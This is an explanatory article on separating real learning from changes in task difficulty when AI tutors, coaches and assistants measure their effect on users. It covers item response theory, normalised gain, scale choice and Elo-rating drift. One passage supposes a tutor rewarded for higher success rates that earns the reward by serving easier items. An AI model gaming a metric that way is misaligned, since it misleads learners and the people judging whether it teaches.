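# Separating real improvement from task difficulty when AI measures its effect on users

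## Why can a user's results change when the user has not?

Software that tutors, coaches or assists people usually logs what its users attempt and how well they do. Developers, schools and employers use these logs to judge whether the software helps, mostly by looking for improvements such as more right answers than last month, more goals met or more hours saved. These figures depend on what the user can do, but also on how hard the tasks were, how much help the software gave and whose results were logged. Measuring improvement therefore requires separating changes in the user from everything else that affects the figures. Educational testing has dealt with this problem for decades, and it now arises for AI systems that measure their own effect on users.

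### A tutor, a coach and an assistant

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes automatic graders for students' conversations with ChatGPT. They identify moments of learning, score each one by whether the student achieved the objective, and track each student's engagement and persistence over time. If a student's scores rise over a term, the student may have learned something or may have asked about easier material.

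In a small trial of coaching for walking, Adams, Sallis and colleagues (*An Adaptive Physical Activity Intervention for Overweight Adults*, 2013) gave pedometers to 20 inactive adults for six months. Half had a fixed goal of 10,000 steps a day, and half got a new goal each day, which an algorithm computed from their own recent walking. People with adaptive goals met them on 58.2% of days, against 22.5% for people with the fixed goal. But the two groups reached 10,000 steps on practically the same share of days (22.6% and 22.5%), so most of the gap in goals met came from the difference in goals. Step counts showed that the adaptive group did increase its walking more, which the percentage of goals met could not have shown.

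Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that works inside Microsoft's office programs. Microsoft gives employers a figure called Copilot Assisted Hours, which counts six minutes for a search, six minutes for a new draft and an hour for the summary of an hour-long meeting, however hard the work was. Microsoft's *Copilot Dashboard* (2025), a notice to customers, announced that these hours would increase, "including for prior months", because the count would now include meetings where users had opened another recap feature. The totals for those months would rise even though nobody's work in them had changed.

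### Ability, difficulty and the missing comparison

An item is a single task or question that somebody can score, such as an exercise, an exam question, a day's step goal or a bug to fix. Ability, written θ, is how well a person can do a kind of task unaided. Difficulty, written b, is how hard an item is for people in general. Test theorists place the two on one scale so they can compare a person with an item. *A Solution to the Measurement Problem in the Idiographic Approach* (Hofman, Jansen and colleagues, 2018) explains that in the simplest model, a person whose ability equals an item's difficulty has an even chance of getting it right, and the chance approaches certainty as ability rises further above difficulty. Because the chance depends on the gap between ability and difficulty, a higher success rate alone doesn't show whether the learner is better or the item is easier.

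A learning gain is the change in a person's unaided ability between two times. "Unaided" matters because a person's results with the AI's help (aided performance) can improve while their results without it (unaided performance) stay the same.

Even a real learning gain may have causes other than the system. Students also have teachers, and people who sign up for a walking programme may have been about to walk more anyway. The benefit of a system is the difference between what happened to its users and what would have happened to them without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers estimate it, most reliably by randomly assigning people to use the system or do something else. In the walking trial, the adaptive group gained 2,728 steps a day after statistical adjustment, and the fixed-goal group gained 1,598. Only the difference of 1,130 steps can count in favour of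 the adaptive programme. That programme also paid people for each goal they met, so Adams and colleagues could not attribute the difference to the goals alone. The trial also does not show how either programme compares with no coaching, because both groups had pedometers, messages and small payments.

OpenAI ran a controlled comparison with more than 300 college students preparing for two exams. The control group studied with ordinary online resources, with AI overviews switched off, while the other students had access to a version of ChatGPT that guides learners through problems. Students with access scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, but their neuroscience results were not distinguishable from the control group's. OpenAI could not have found either result from the students' chat logs alone, because the logs contain no data on those who studied without the chatbot.

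### Four explanations for a change in results

Results may change because the person, the items, or the help changed, or because the record covers a different set of people and tasks. Often several of these change together.

A user's results can change because learning has raised their ability or forgetting has lowered it. Results can also change for temporary reasons that have little to do with either. Pelánek, Řihák and Papoušek point out in *Impact of Data Collection on Interpretation and Evaluation of Student Models* that newcomers may do badly on their first items because they are still getting used to the interface, and that tiredness can lower performance on the last ones.

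Tasks get harder over time in almost any course, because teachers and software both tend to start with easy material. A student who learns steadily can therefore have a flat or falling success rate. Outside education, users often choose their own tasks. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some programmers switched to types of task that suited the AI's strengths once they had AI agents to work with (METR, 2026).

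The help a user gets changes whenever a company updates its product. If an AI tutor begins to give fuller hints, the same student will get more of the same items right, but will probably lose much of that advantage on a test without hints. METR's experiments show how much a change of tools might affect the results of people who are already skilled. Experienced open-source programmers listed tasks they planned to do, and researchers decided at random whether AI was allowed for each one. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a second study, which began that August with newer tools, ten of the original programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI than without. The programmers themselves probably had not changed that much in a few months, though they may have become better at using AI. However, the second estimate is compatible with anything from 38% less time to 9% more.

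The speedup estimate is also uncertain because the mix of programmers and tasks in the study had changed along with the tools. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and more programmers now declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for fear of having to do them unaided. One finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The missing people and tasks were probably those where AI helped most, so METR believes that its figures understate the true speedup and treats them as very weak evidence of its size. Random assignment did not prevent this, because programmers stayed away or held tasks back before assignment, and some dropped tasks after learning that they would have to work without AI.

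Selection can also make users appear to improve when none of them has. Pelánek and colleagues describe two kinds of student who learn nothing, one with a constant success rate of 50% and the other with a constant 80%. Suppose there are equal numbers of each and the weaker students give up sooner. As they leave, the average success rate climbs from 65% towards 80%, so a chart of success against practice appears to show learning. If a system instead releases students once they have mastered a topic, the stronger students leave earlier, and the same chart understates what students learned.

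### Easy and hard items

Harder items can lower a learner's overall score even as the learner improves. For example, a learner answers 90% of easy items and 40% of hard ones correctly, then 95% and 50% after some weeks of practice. Over the same weeks, the software reduces the share of easy items from 80% to 20%, as a good tutor might for a student who is doing well. The learner's overall score falls from 80% to 59%.

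| | Share of easy items | Success on easy items | Success on hard items | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner improves: before | 80% | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Learner improves: after | 20% | 95% | 50% | 59% |
| Learner does not change: before | 20% | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| Learner does not change: after | 80% | 90% | 40% | 80% |

Overall success is the average of the two rates, weighted by the share of each kind of item. At the start that is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40%, or 80%. At the end it is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 50%, or 59%. The learner improved on both kinds of item, but overall success fell by 21 points. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses in the total.

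The lower half of the table shows the opposite case. The second learner learns nothing, succeeding on 90% of easy items and 40% of hard ones throughout, but overall success rises from 50% to 80% because the software increases the share of easy items from 20% to 80%. Anyone who compared the two learners by overall success would conclude that the second had made great progress and the first had gone backwards.

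One way to correct for this is to hold the mix of easy and hard items constant. If 80% of the first learner's items had been easy at both times, overall success would have risen from 80% to 86%, a gain of six points. If 20% had been easy at both times, it would have risen from 50% to 59%, a gain of nine. Both calculations get the direction right, unlike the raw figure, but the gains differ in size because a percentage point of success does not represent a fixed amount of ability. The method also assumes that the items have been sorted correctly into easy and hard, and that the items within each group are equally difficult.

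### The flat line

Many systems go further and continuously adjust difficulty to keep each user's success rate near a target. One example is Math Garden, a Dutch website where children practise arithmetic. It is one of a group of practice sites with about 40,000 players a week in total. *Psychometrics of an Elo-based large-scale online learning system* (Vermeiren, Kruis and colleagues, 2025) describes how these sites work. After each answer, the software updates its estimates of the child's ability and the item's difficulty. It then selects items that the child should get right with a set probability, which is 90% on the easy setting, 75% on the moderate one and 60% on the difficult one. Each answer would be most informative at 50%, but failing half the time would discourage children from practising.

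Success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty, and the software keeps that gap constant. If a child's ability rises by one unit, the difficulty of the items also rises by one unit, and the child still gets three in four right. The success rate therefore stays flat whether the child learns a great deal or nothing. Hofman and colleagues plot 15 weeks of one child's multiplication, and the growth appears in the difficulty of the problems, which progress from easy items at the start to ones such as 19 × 100 about two months later. The virtual coins that children win for correct answers also depend on how often they play, not on how good they are. The success rate does change when a child changes the difficulty setting. Moving from easy to difficult should cut it from 90% to 60% immediately, though the child has forgotten nothing.

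School testing companies met this problem long ago. They measure growth as the change in a score that accounts for question difficulty, rather than as a percentage of right answers. Students typically get about half the questions on an adaptive test right, according to NWEA's *What is computer adaptive testing (CAT) in education?*, and a student who answers harder questions correctly scores higher than one who answers the same number of easier questions correctly.

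In practice, the success rate in an adaptive system is never perfectly flat. Hirose (2025) notes in *Analytics of Adaptive Online Testing in Practice Over a Decade* that an adaptive test of only five or seven questions may not bring success close to 50%. The child in the multiplication plot answered many hard problems in a row correctly, which the model did not predict. A rise in the success rate may therefore mean only that the software's estimate has fallen behind the user's ability.

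Coaching software can produce the same line. *Adaptive goal setting and financial incentives* (Adams, Hurley and colleagues, 2017) describes a later trial with 96 people. Each person's last nine daily step counts were ranked, and the next goal was set at the 60th percentile, the sixth-lowest of the nine. The rule was designed so that people would meet about 40% of their goals. Walking in the adaptive-goal groups nevertheless rose by 2,149 steps a day over its starting level. The target rate would also stay the same if people walked less, because their goals would fall too. The actual rate can differ from the target. In the smaller trial, people met 58.2% of the goals set by the same rule, perhaps because those who knew their goal kept walking until they reached it.

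### When the figures guide decisions

A misleading chart does more harm when a company uses it to choose between two versions of a product than when people only look at it. Suppose the improving learner in the table used one version of a tutor and the unchanged learner used another. A team that ranked the versions by the change in overall success would keep the one that taught nothing. Companies can be tempted to make this choice because what pleases users and what teaches them can differ. In *How Duolingo's AI Learns What You Need to Learn*, Brust and Bicknell recall that Duolingo often faced trade-offs between learning and engagement.

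The figures can also become targets. Microsoft encourages business leaders to increase their assisted hours, although its documentation for the report that contains this figure warns that Copilot is probably not the only cause of the differences shown. OpenAI wants its measurements to provide "a mechanism to improve models based on those outcomes". An AI tutor's estimates determine which items its students see next, and therefore what data will be available to check those estimates. If training then rewards the tutor for a higher success rate, it will earn that reward for giving easier items just as it would for teaching better.

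## How does item response theory separate ability from difficulty?

In the 1950s, test makers began to develop measures of achievement that would not depend on which questions a person answered. This work led to item response theory, a family of statistical models that give the probability that a particular person will answer a particular item correctly. An analyst can then work backwards from a set of answers to the ability that best explains them. *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* (Ballou, 2009) reports that most of the best-known achievement tests now use these models to produce scores.

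### The Rasch model

The simplest model bears the name of Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician who published it in 1960. It uses one number for the person, ability θ, and one for the item, difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A person whose ability equals the item's difficulty (θ = b) has a 50% chance of answering correctly. That chance rises to 73% if their ability is one logit above the difficulty and 88% if it is two logits above, and falls to 27% if it is one logit below.

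Ability and difficulty become separate terms when the formula is written in log-odds. The odds of success, P/(1 − P), equal exp(θ − b), so their natural logarithm is θ − b. Take two learners with abilities of 0 and 1. Their chances of success are 50% and 73% on an item of difficulty 0, and 12% and 27% on an item of difficulty 2. The gap shrinks from 23 to 15 percentage points, but in log-odds it is one logit both times, because b cancels when we subtract one learner's log-odds from the other's. For the same reason, the difference in difficulty between two items does not depend on who answers them. The probabilities depend only on θ − b, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Choi (2026) notes in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* that, by convention, zero is usually the average ability of the people whose answers test makers used for calibration.

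### Discrimination and guessing

Some items separate strong learners from weak ones better than others do. The two-parameter model therefore adds a number a for each item, its discrimination:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The probability still depends on the distance between person and item, but the discrimination now weights that distance (*Measurement Induced Confounding*, 2026). With a discrimination of 1, a learner who moves from one logit below an item to one logit above it goes from a 27% chance of answering correctly to a 73% chance. With a discrimination of 2, the same learner goes from 12% to 88%. An item with a discrimination near zero is almost useless for measurement because everyone has about the same chance of answering it correctly.

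In multiple-choice tests, people who know nothing still get some answers right. The three-parameter model allows for this with a minimum chance of success, c:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

For a question with four options, the guessing parameter c is usually about 0.25. Guessing raises the chance of success above 50% for a person whose ability equals the item's difficulty. If c is 0.2, that person succeeds 60% of the time. Hou, Katinskaia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit assessment of language learning during practice as accurate as explicit testing*, used this model in Revita, a language tutor with a bank of 3,390 multiple-choice questions for learners of Russian. The model has no term for slips by people who know the answer, so they added a 5% chance of a slip to their simulations. Partchev (2004), in *A visual guide to item response theory*, raises the more basic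 objection that the model treats guessing as a property of the item, even though some people guess more readily than others.

### From answers to ability

Test makers first calibrate the items by giving them to a large group of people and estimating each item's parameters from the answers. From then on, they treat those parameters as known. A new person's estimated ability is the value of θ that makes that person's answers most probable, called the maximum likelihood estimate.

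Suppose a learner answers ten items, all of difficulty −1, and gets eight right. Under the Rasch model, if P is the chance of getting each item right, the probability of those answers is P⁸(1 − P)², which is highest when P is 0.8. The learner's log-odds are then ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and adding the difficulty of −1 gives an ability of 0.39. Some weeks later, the same learner gets six of ten items right, all of difficulty 1. The log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and the ability is 1.41. The raw score fell by 20 percentage points while the estimated ability rose by 1.02 logits.

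When the items differ in difficulty, a computer has to search for the best ability estimate. The textbook *The Basics of Item Response Theory* gives an example with three items of difficulty −1, 0 and 1 and discriminations of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8. The person gets the easiest and hardest items right and misses the middle one. The search starts from a guess of 1.0. A person of that ability should have done better, so the estimate drops to 0.23, then rises to 0.32 and stays there. Under the Rasch model, only the number of right answers affects the estimate, provided everyone takes the same items. Under the other two models, it also matters which items were right, since success on a highly discriminating item counts for more.

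The method cannot estimate ability for people who get everything right or everything wrong, because no finite ability fits their answers best. Many scoring programs avoid this by combining the answers with a prior expectation, usually that the person is about average. When there are few answers, the resulting scores shrink towards that average. Gilbert, Soland and Domingue (2025), in *The Sensitivity of Value-Added Estimates to Test Scoring Decisions*, warn that scoring everyone against one common average tends to understate the effect of a treatment in a trial. In a practice app, shrinkage could also create false growth, because a strong newcomer's estimate starts close to average and rises as answers accumulate, even if the newcomer learns nothing.

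### How certain is the gain?

In the Rasch model, each answer carries P(1 − P) units of information about ability. This is largest, at 0.25, when the person has an even chance of answering correctly. The standard error of an ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. At the first test, the learner's ten items carry 10 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.6 units, so the standard error is 0.79. At the second, they carry 10 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 2.4 units, so it is 0.65. To get the standard error of the gain, we square the two standard errors, add them and take the square root, which gives 1.02.

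| Items at each test | First ability (standard error) | Second ability (standard error) | Gain (standard error) | 95% range for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 (0.79) | 1.41 (0.65) | 1.02 (1.02) | −0.98 to 3.02 |
| 100 | 0.39 (0.25) | 1.41 (0.20) | 1.02 (0.32) | 0.39 to 1.65 |

With ten items per test, the estimated gain is no larger than its standard error, and a learner who had not changed would show a gain at least this large about one time in six. Better-matched items would help only a little, since the standard error would still be 0.89 if the learner had an even chance of answering each of the twenty items correctly. With the same success rates, about 40 items per test would be just enough to put the whole range for the gain above zero, and 100 would be more than enough.

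If each item had four options, so that users could guess, and the difficulties stayed the same, the estimated gain would fall to 0.85 logits and its standard error would rise to 1.20. All these figures also treat the difficulties as exactly known, so any calibration error would add to the uncertainty. Progress reports after every short quiz are therefore mostly noise, unless the system pools data from many quizzes or many users.

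### What the estimate assumes

The calculation assumes that ability stays fixed while the person answers. This is reasonable for an exam but much less so for practice, where a tutor gives feedback and hints to change what the learner can do. If ability rises during a session, the estimate falls between the starting and final values, so it understates what the learner can do by the end. In *T-SKIRT*, Ekanadham and Karklin (2015) predicted students' next answers more accurately with a model in which ability could change during practice.

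All the items must also measure the same ability. Suppose a learner has an ability of 1 in algebra and −1 in geometry, and takes a test with equal numbers of algebra and geometry items, all of difficulty 0. The learner gets about half of them right, and the ability estimate is 0. If the next test is all algebra, the estimate rises by one logit to 1, even though the learner hasn't learned anything.

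Learning can change what an item measures. An arithmetic word problem mostly tests reading for a child who reads poorly, and arithmetic for one who reads well. A child who learns to read will do better on such problems without learning any arithmetic. The psychometrician Wendy Yen, whom Ballou quotes, raised a similar difficulty about early reading, where children learn the names of letters, their sounds and the meanings of groups of letters on different days. It is hard to say how many units apart these achievements are on a single scale.

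A single estimate of change can also hide gains and losses that offset each other. In *Estimating the dimensionality of learning*, Federiakin, Zlatkin-Troitschanskaia and Walstad (2024) studied 929 economics students at German universities who answered the same 25 questions a year apart. A model with one ability fitted the answers well. But among students whose overall ability appeared unchanged, some gained on many questions and lost on many others, while some changed hardly any answers. Students who gained on more questions also tended to lose on more, and Federiakin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that students forget some material as they learn more. Chance could explain at least part of this pattern, because a student with an even chance of answering each of many questions correctly will often get some right only the first time and others only the second. The reliability of the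 change estimates, roughly the share of their variation that reflects real differences between students, was only 0.37, compared with 0.83 for initial ability.

Multiplying the probabilities of separate answers is valid only if the answers are independent among people of equal ability. Psychometricians call this local independence, and *Human- vs. AI-generated tests* (2025) defines it as independence given the single trait that the test measures. It fails when several questions refer to one passage, or when a hint for one exercise gives away the next. If the ten items on the first test had been five pairs, with both items in a pair always right or wrong together, they would have provided only as much information as five items. The ability estimate would be the same, but its true standard error would be 1.12 rather than 0.79.

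The Rasch model also requires that items have the same order of difficulty for everyone. Items that differ in discrimination break this rule. If two items both have difficulty 0, the one with higher discrimination is harder for a learner at −1 but easier for a learner at 1. The two-parameter model allows for this, but no version described here allows for an item that is unusually easy for one person. Suppose the tutor had drilled our learner on the type of question in the second test, so that those items were only as hard for this learner as items of difficulty 0. The second ability would then be 0.41 instead of 1.41, and almost all of the gain would disappear.

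### Percentage points, normalised gain and logits

Most teachers who test a class before and after a course use simpler measures than logits. The simplest is the gain in percentage points, which penalises classes that start high, since a class with 80% on the pre-test can gain at most 20 points. In 1998 the physicist Richard Hake proposed dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (post-test − pre-test) / (100% − pre-test)

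A class that goes from 40% to 70% has gained 30 of a possible 60 points, a normalised gain of 0.5. The formula only makes sense if the tests given before and after are the same or equally hard. For the learner in the worked example, whose items got harder, it gives (60 − 80)/(100 − 80), or −1, which would suggest a large loss.

Even on a single test, the same normalised gain can correspond to very different gains in ability. *Interpreting gains and losses in conceptual test using Item Response Theory* (Parmentier and Lamine, 2018) shows this for an imaginary test on which the expected score follows the Rasch curve.

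| Pre-test | Post-test | Gain in percentage points | Normalised gain | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 39% | 31 | 0.34 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 54% | 24 | 0.34 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 87% | 7 | 0.34 | 0.5 |

By normalised gain, the three groups learned the same amount. By logits, the weakest group learned four times as much as the strongest.

Researchers disagree about whether normalised gain favours well-prepared students in real courses. Hake defended the measure because it did not depend on where a class started, and Bao (2007), in *Dynamic Models of Learning and Education Measurement*, gives its correlation with pre-test scores in Hake's data as 0.02. Bao also answers the complaint that the measure has no theoretical basis by deriving it from a probability model of learning. But Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*,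 found a correlation of 0.43 across 89 science and mathematics courses. Cohen's d, which divides the gain by the spread of scores, had no reliable correlation with pre-test scores. In the 43 courses where they could compare men and women, men almost always had higher pre-test scores. Men learned more in 33 of those courses as measured by normalised gain, and in 22 as measured by Cohen's d.

Nissen and colleagues conclude that normalised gain is biased. *Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019) reports one reply, that students with high pre-test scores may also be better at scientific reasoning and so really learn more. A correlation between pre-test scores and normalised gain counts against the measure only if better-prepared students don't in fact learn more, and we could find that out only with a measure of learning we already trusted.

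Changing the measure reversed the conclusion of at least one large study. More than 13,000 students took the Force Concept Inventory, a test of 30 multiple-choice questions on Newtonian mechanics, before and after an introductory physics course. An earlier analysis counted how many of their answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Students with higher pre-test scores corrected a larger share of their wrong answers and lost a smaller share of their right ones, so they seemed to learn more and forget less.

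Parmentier and Lamine calculated that if nobody learned anything, students who scored 50% would still turn about 35% of their wrong answers right on a second attempt, and about 35% of their right answers wrong. Stronger students would correct more of their mistakes because they are more likely to get an answer right on any attempt, so their apparent advantage could arise without any learning. In an actual retest within a week, students with an average score of 47% switched less often, 18% in one direction and 20% in the other. Parmentier and Lamine suggest that these students remembered some of their earlier answers, though the model may also overstate the role of chance.

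After the scores were converted to ability, the students who started lowest had gained the most. This may reflect differences between schools rather than physics courses working better for weak students. Over 10,000 of the students were at American high schools and the rest were at colleges and universities, where both the students and the teaching may differ. The result also depends on a logit representing the same amount of learning at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

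### Is a logit always the same amount of learning?

The Rasch model can also be written as P = A/(A + D), where A = exp(θ) and D = exp(b). Suppose one tutor takes a beginner from 0 to 1.2 logits and another takes an advanced learner from 2 to 3. In logits, the beginner gained more. On the A scale, the beginner went from 1 to 3.3 and the advanced learner from 7.4 to 20.1, so the advanced learner gained over five times as much. No amount of answer data could show which scale is correct, because the two forms of the model give identical probabilities for every answer.

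The same method works with any transformation that keeps people in the same order, as long as the item curves change to match. The psychometricians Frederic Lord and Robert Mislevy concluded that a good fit between model and data establishes at most the order of people's abilities. Rebecca Zwick went further and argued that claims of equal intervals are meaningless for something nobody can observe directly. If a learner's ability rises on one of these scales, it rises on all of them, and if two learners start level, the one who finishes higher has gained more on every scale. But when learners start at different levels, comparisons and averages of their gains can depend on the scale chosen. This affects a company that asks whether its tutor helps beginners more than advanced users.

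Ballou thinks the sceptics overlook some of the information in the answers. A learner of ability 1 has the same chance on an item of difficulty 1 as a learner of ability 0 has on an item of difficulty 0, so making the item one logit harder exactly offsets the difference between the two learners. The same increase in difficulty also offsets the difference between learners of ability 2 and 3, and in that sense the two differences are equal. If all such comparisons agree with each other, a theorem guarantees that only the zero and the unit of the scale can be chosen freely. On the A scale, these equal differences become equal ratios.

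But Ballou doubts that real tests meet these conditions, or that anyone could easily check. Each person answers too few items, and test makers discard items that do not fit their chosen model. Even a scale that met the conditions might not capture what people mean by learning. Under the Rasch model, raising a person's chance of answering an item correctly from 10% to 90% takes a gain of 4.4 logits, whether the item tests simple addition or advanced calculus, though the two gains would not require the same hours of study or teaching.

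Ballou's example of a suspect scale is the Comprehensive Test of Basic Skills, an American school test that switched to item response theory in 1981. Average reading scores rose by 91 points between the first and second grades, but by only 5 between the eleventh and twelfth. In mathematical computation, the rises were 186 and 0. Older pupils may well improve less at computation, because schools have largely stopped teaching it by then. But the scale may also compress differences at the top, and we cannot tell from the scores alone how much of the slowdown is real. Yen answered that users should choose the best scale for a purpose and stop looking for a single right one.

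Choi tried to give the numbers a fixed meaning with a scale that runs from 0, for a person who can do none of the tasks in a defined domain, to 1, for a person who can do all of them. In three simulations, this scale measured people no better than ordinary item response theory did. When Choi rescored a law school admission test, a perfect score came out as 67%, 75% or 100% of mastery, depending on the estimation method.

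These choices affect decisions about teachers and schools in the United States, where value-added models estimate how much each has contributed to pupils' test scores. Gilbert and colleagues report that Soland (2017), in *Is teacher value added a matter of scale?*, applied extremely mild transformations to a test scale and substantially changed the odds that a teacher would count as a high or low performer. Gilbert and colleagues also scored the same answers by several methods in 18 sets of educational data. The scores correlated highly, yet a teacher's or school's percentile rank varied by more than 20 points on average, partly because of the shape of the scale and partly because the methods weight items differently. Ranks varied less where every pupil had answered every item, which seldom happens when software picks the items for each user.

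## When can learning not be told apart from a change in the tasks?

The worked examples so far assumed that the difficulty of every item was known from calibration. A practice platform may have far too many items to calibrate. Prowise Learn, the group of Dutch practice sites that includes Math Garden, has about 160,000, and Vermeiren and colleagues regard calibrating them all in advance as unattainable. The platform instead estimates the difficulty of its items from the same answers it uses to measure its learners. Some of the resulting records cannot show whether the learners have become better or the items easier.

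### Two explanations for the same answers

The Rasch model's predictions depend only on θ − b, ability minus difficulty, so adding the same constant c to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction: (θ + c) − (b + c) = θ − b. This causes no problem on a single test, where everyone shares the same zero, but the constant may have changed on a second test. If a class's success rate rises from 50% to 73%, the gap between ability and difficulty has grown by one logit. The class may have gained one logit on equally hard items, nothing on items that were one logit easier, or three logits on items that were two logits harder.

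Pelánek and colleagues give a simple case in which this problem has no solution. Every student meets the items in the same order. Ability rises by Δ with each item, and each item is harder than the last by Δ′, so that after k items:

θₖ = θ₀ + kΔ

bₖ = b₀ + kΔ′

The log-odds of success are the difference between the two:

θₖ − bₖ = (θ₀ − b₀) + k(Δ − Δ′)

Only the difference between Δ and Δ′ affects the answers. If both are zero, nobody learns and the items are equally hard. If both are 0.5, students learn quickly and the items get harder just as fast. The table compares the two cases for a student who starts one logit above the first item.

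| Items completed | No learning: ability | No learning: difficulty | Fast learning: ability | Fast learning: difficulty | Chance of success in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 73% |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 73% |

The fast learner gains five logits over ten items, enough to raise the chance of answering a given item correctly from 7.6% to 92.4%. The other student gains nothing, yet their expected results are identical. Data from a million more students would not help tell the two apart, because every student would get the same items in the same order.

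The same problem arises without the straight lines in this example, which only make the algebra easier. If everyone gets a certain item seventh, the data contain only the combined effect of its difficulty and whatever students typically learned from the first six. An analyst can attribute any amount of shared learning to a change in the items, or the reverse, and the fit will be equally good.

Students' answers can still be used to estimate differences in how much they learned. If one student gains 0.6 logits per item and another gains 0.4, the difference of 0.2 can be estimated, though the same answers would also fit gains of 0.2 and zero. A company that randomly assigned students to two versions of a tutor, with the same items in the same order, could therefore find out which version taught more, but could not tell from those answers whether either version taught anything.

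To measure the learning itself, an analyst needs information from outside this pattern. The analyst can use items whose difficulty is already known from earlier calibration or, less reliably, from a language model's estimate. Records of different people who attempted the same item at different stages of practice can also provide this information. Many platforms have plenty of these records, but their rating formulas still attribute part of the learning to the items.

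### Elo ratings

Arpad Elo devised the formula in 1960 for the United States Chess Federation, to update chess players' ratings after each game. Learning platforms treat each answer as a game between a learner and an item, which the learner wins by answering correctly. Their ratings estimate the learner's ability and the item's difficulty.

The software first uses the current ratings and the Rasch formula to calculate the expected score, E, which is the learner's chance of success. It then compares E with the actual score, S, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. (Prowise Learn also counts speed.) Finally, it moves both ratings by the same amount in opposite directions:

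new θ = old θ + K(S − E)

new b = old b − K(S − E)

The constant K determines how far one answer can move a rating. With K = 0.3, a learner rated 1.1 has an expected score of 0.75 on an item rated 0. A right answer raises the learner's rating by 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 and lowers the item's by the same amount. A wrong answer moves both ratings by 0.225 in the opposite directions. If the ratings are accurate, the learner gets three in four such items right, and the gains and losses cancel.

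If the learner's real ability then rises by one logit, the chance of success becomes 89%, while the software still predicts 75%. On average, each answer raises the learner's rating by 0.3 × 0.14, or 0.042, as intended. But it also lowers the item's rating by 0.042, even though the item is as hard as before. A better result than predicted could mean that the learner is better than rated or that the item is easier than rated, and the formula always splits the correction equally between the two.

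Across a whole platform, the items' share can be much more than half. Every point a learner gains comes from an item, so the total of all ratings never changes. If 1,000 learners each gain one logit by practising on 200 items, the predictions become right again once the average gap between learners and items grows by one logit. If the average learner's rating rises by x and the average item's falls by y, then x + y = 1 and 1,000x = 200y. The learners' average therefore rises by only 0.17 while the items' average falls by 0.83, so five-sixths of the learning is recorded as a fall in difficulty. Using a smaller K for items than for learners would shift more of the gain to the learners, but not all of it.

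Individual ratings are also noisy. Brinkhuis and Maris (2009), in *Dynamic Parameter Estimation in Student Monitoring Systems*, an early analysis of Elo for educational use, point out that an estimate keeps fluctuating around its true value instead of settling on it. Bolsinova, Gergely and Brinkhuis (2025), in *Keeping Elo alive*, simulated learners whose ability never changed. With K at 0.3 and items chosen at random, a typical learner's rating had a standard deviation of 0.41 logits (a variance of 0.168). Two ratings of the same learner, taken far enough apart to be independent, would differ by more than 0.58 logits about one time in three.

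A smaller K reduces the noise but makes the ratings slower to follow real changes. In the simulations, halving K roughly doubled the number of answers a rating needed to reach its stable level. Vermeiren, Hofman and colleagues (2026) find in *Balancing stability and flexibility* that current Elo systems either cannot follow rapid changes in ability or fail to balance accuracy and speed. Prowise Learn raises K for learners who repeatedly do better or worse than expected, and lowers it again when their results above and below expectation balance out.

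### Falling difficulty at Prowise Learn

In Prowise Learn's early records, the average item rating in one game dropped from 5 to −4 in two years. Vermeiren and colleagues say that this was to be expected in hindsight, because items lose rating points when learners improve. They also plot one learner's ratings, which fell along with those of the items, so the child appeared to be getting worse. A parent or teacher who saw only the child's ratings could not have known that the whole scale was shifting downward.

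The drift did not affect comparisons at a single moment. If all the ratings fall together, the order of the learners doesn't change, and neither do the gaps between learner and item ratings, which the software uses to choose the next item. Active learners continued to get suitable items.

A child who takes a long break from playing keeps an old rating while the items' ratings continue to fall. If the child's rating is 2 and all the items fall by 3 during the break, the software will look for an item rated about 0.9 when the child returns, which should give a 75% chance of success. But that item was rated 3.9 before the break, when a child with a rating of 2 had only a 13% chance of getting it right. The child would probably fail several items in a row and might seem to have forgotten a great deal.

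*A Multivariate Elo-based Learner Model for Adaptive Educational Systems* (2019) describes a similar weakness after a pilot in a database course at the University of Queensland. Its model seemed unsuited to long-term use, where students' knowledge grows but the items stay equally difficult.

Prowise Learn stopped the drift by changing how it updates item ratings. The learner's rating still changes after every answer, but an item's rating changes only when the same learner does better than expected on one item and worse than expected on the next, or the reverse, within one session. The software then averages the sizes of the two corrections, lowers the rating of the item the learner did better on by that average, and raises the other item's rating equally. For example, if the learner had a 75% chance of answering each item correctly and K is 0.3, the separate corrections would be 0.075 for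 the correct answer and 0.225 for the wrong one. The item answered correctly therefore falls by 0.15 and the other rises by 0.15.

Paired updates work because when the same person gets one item right and another wrong moments apart, that is evidence about which item is harder, whatever the person's ability. The updates keep the average item rating fixed, so growth in ability has to appear in the learners' ratings. About 35% of answers lead to an item update, which is enough for a platform that collects a million answers a day but might be too few for a small one. After Prowise Learn introduced paired updates in 2011, the average item rating stabilised and the rating of the learner in the plot began to rise.

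Paired updates hold the average difficulty of the items fixed, so they cannot detect whether the items have become easier overall. That is reasonable for arithmetic problems such as 7 × 8. But if a platform added an on-screen calculator, every problem would become easier while the item average stayed fixed, and the learners' ratings would rise as if they had learned.

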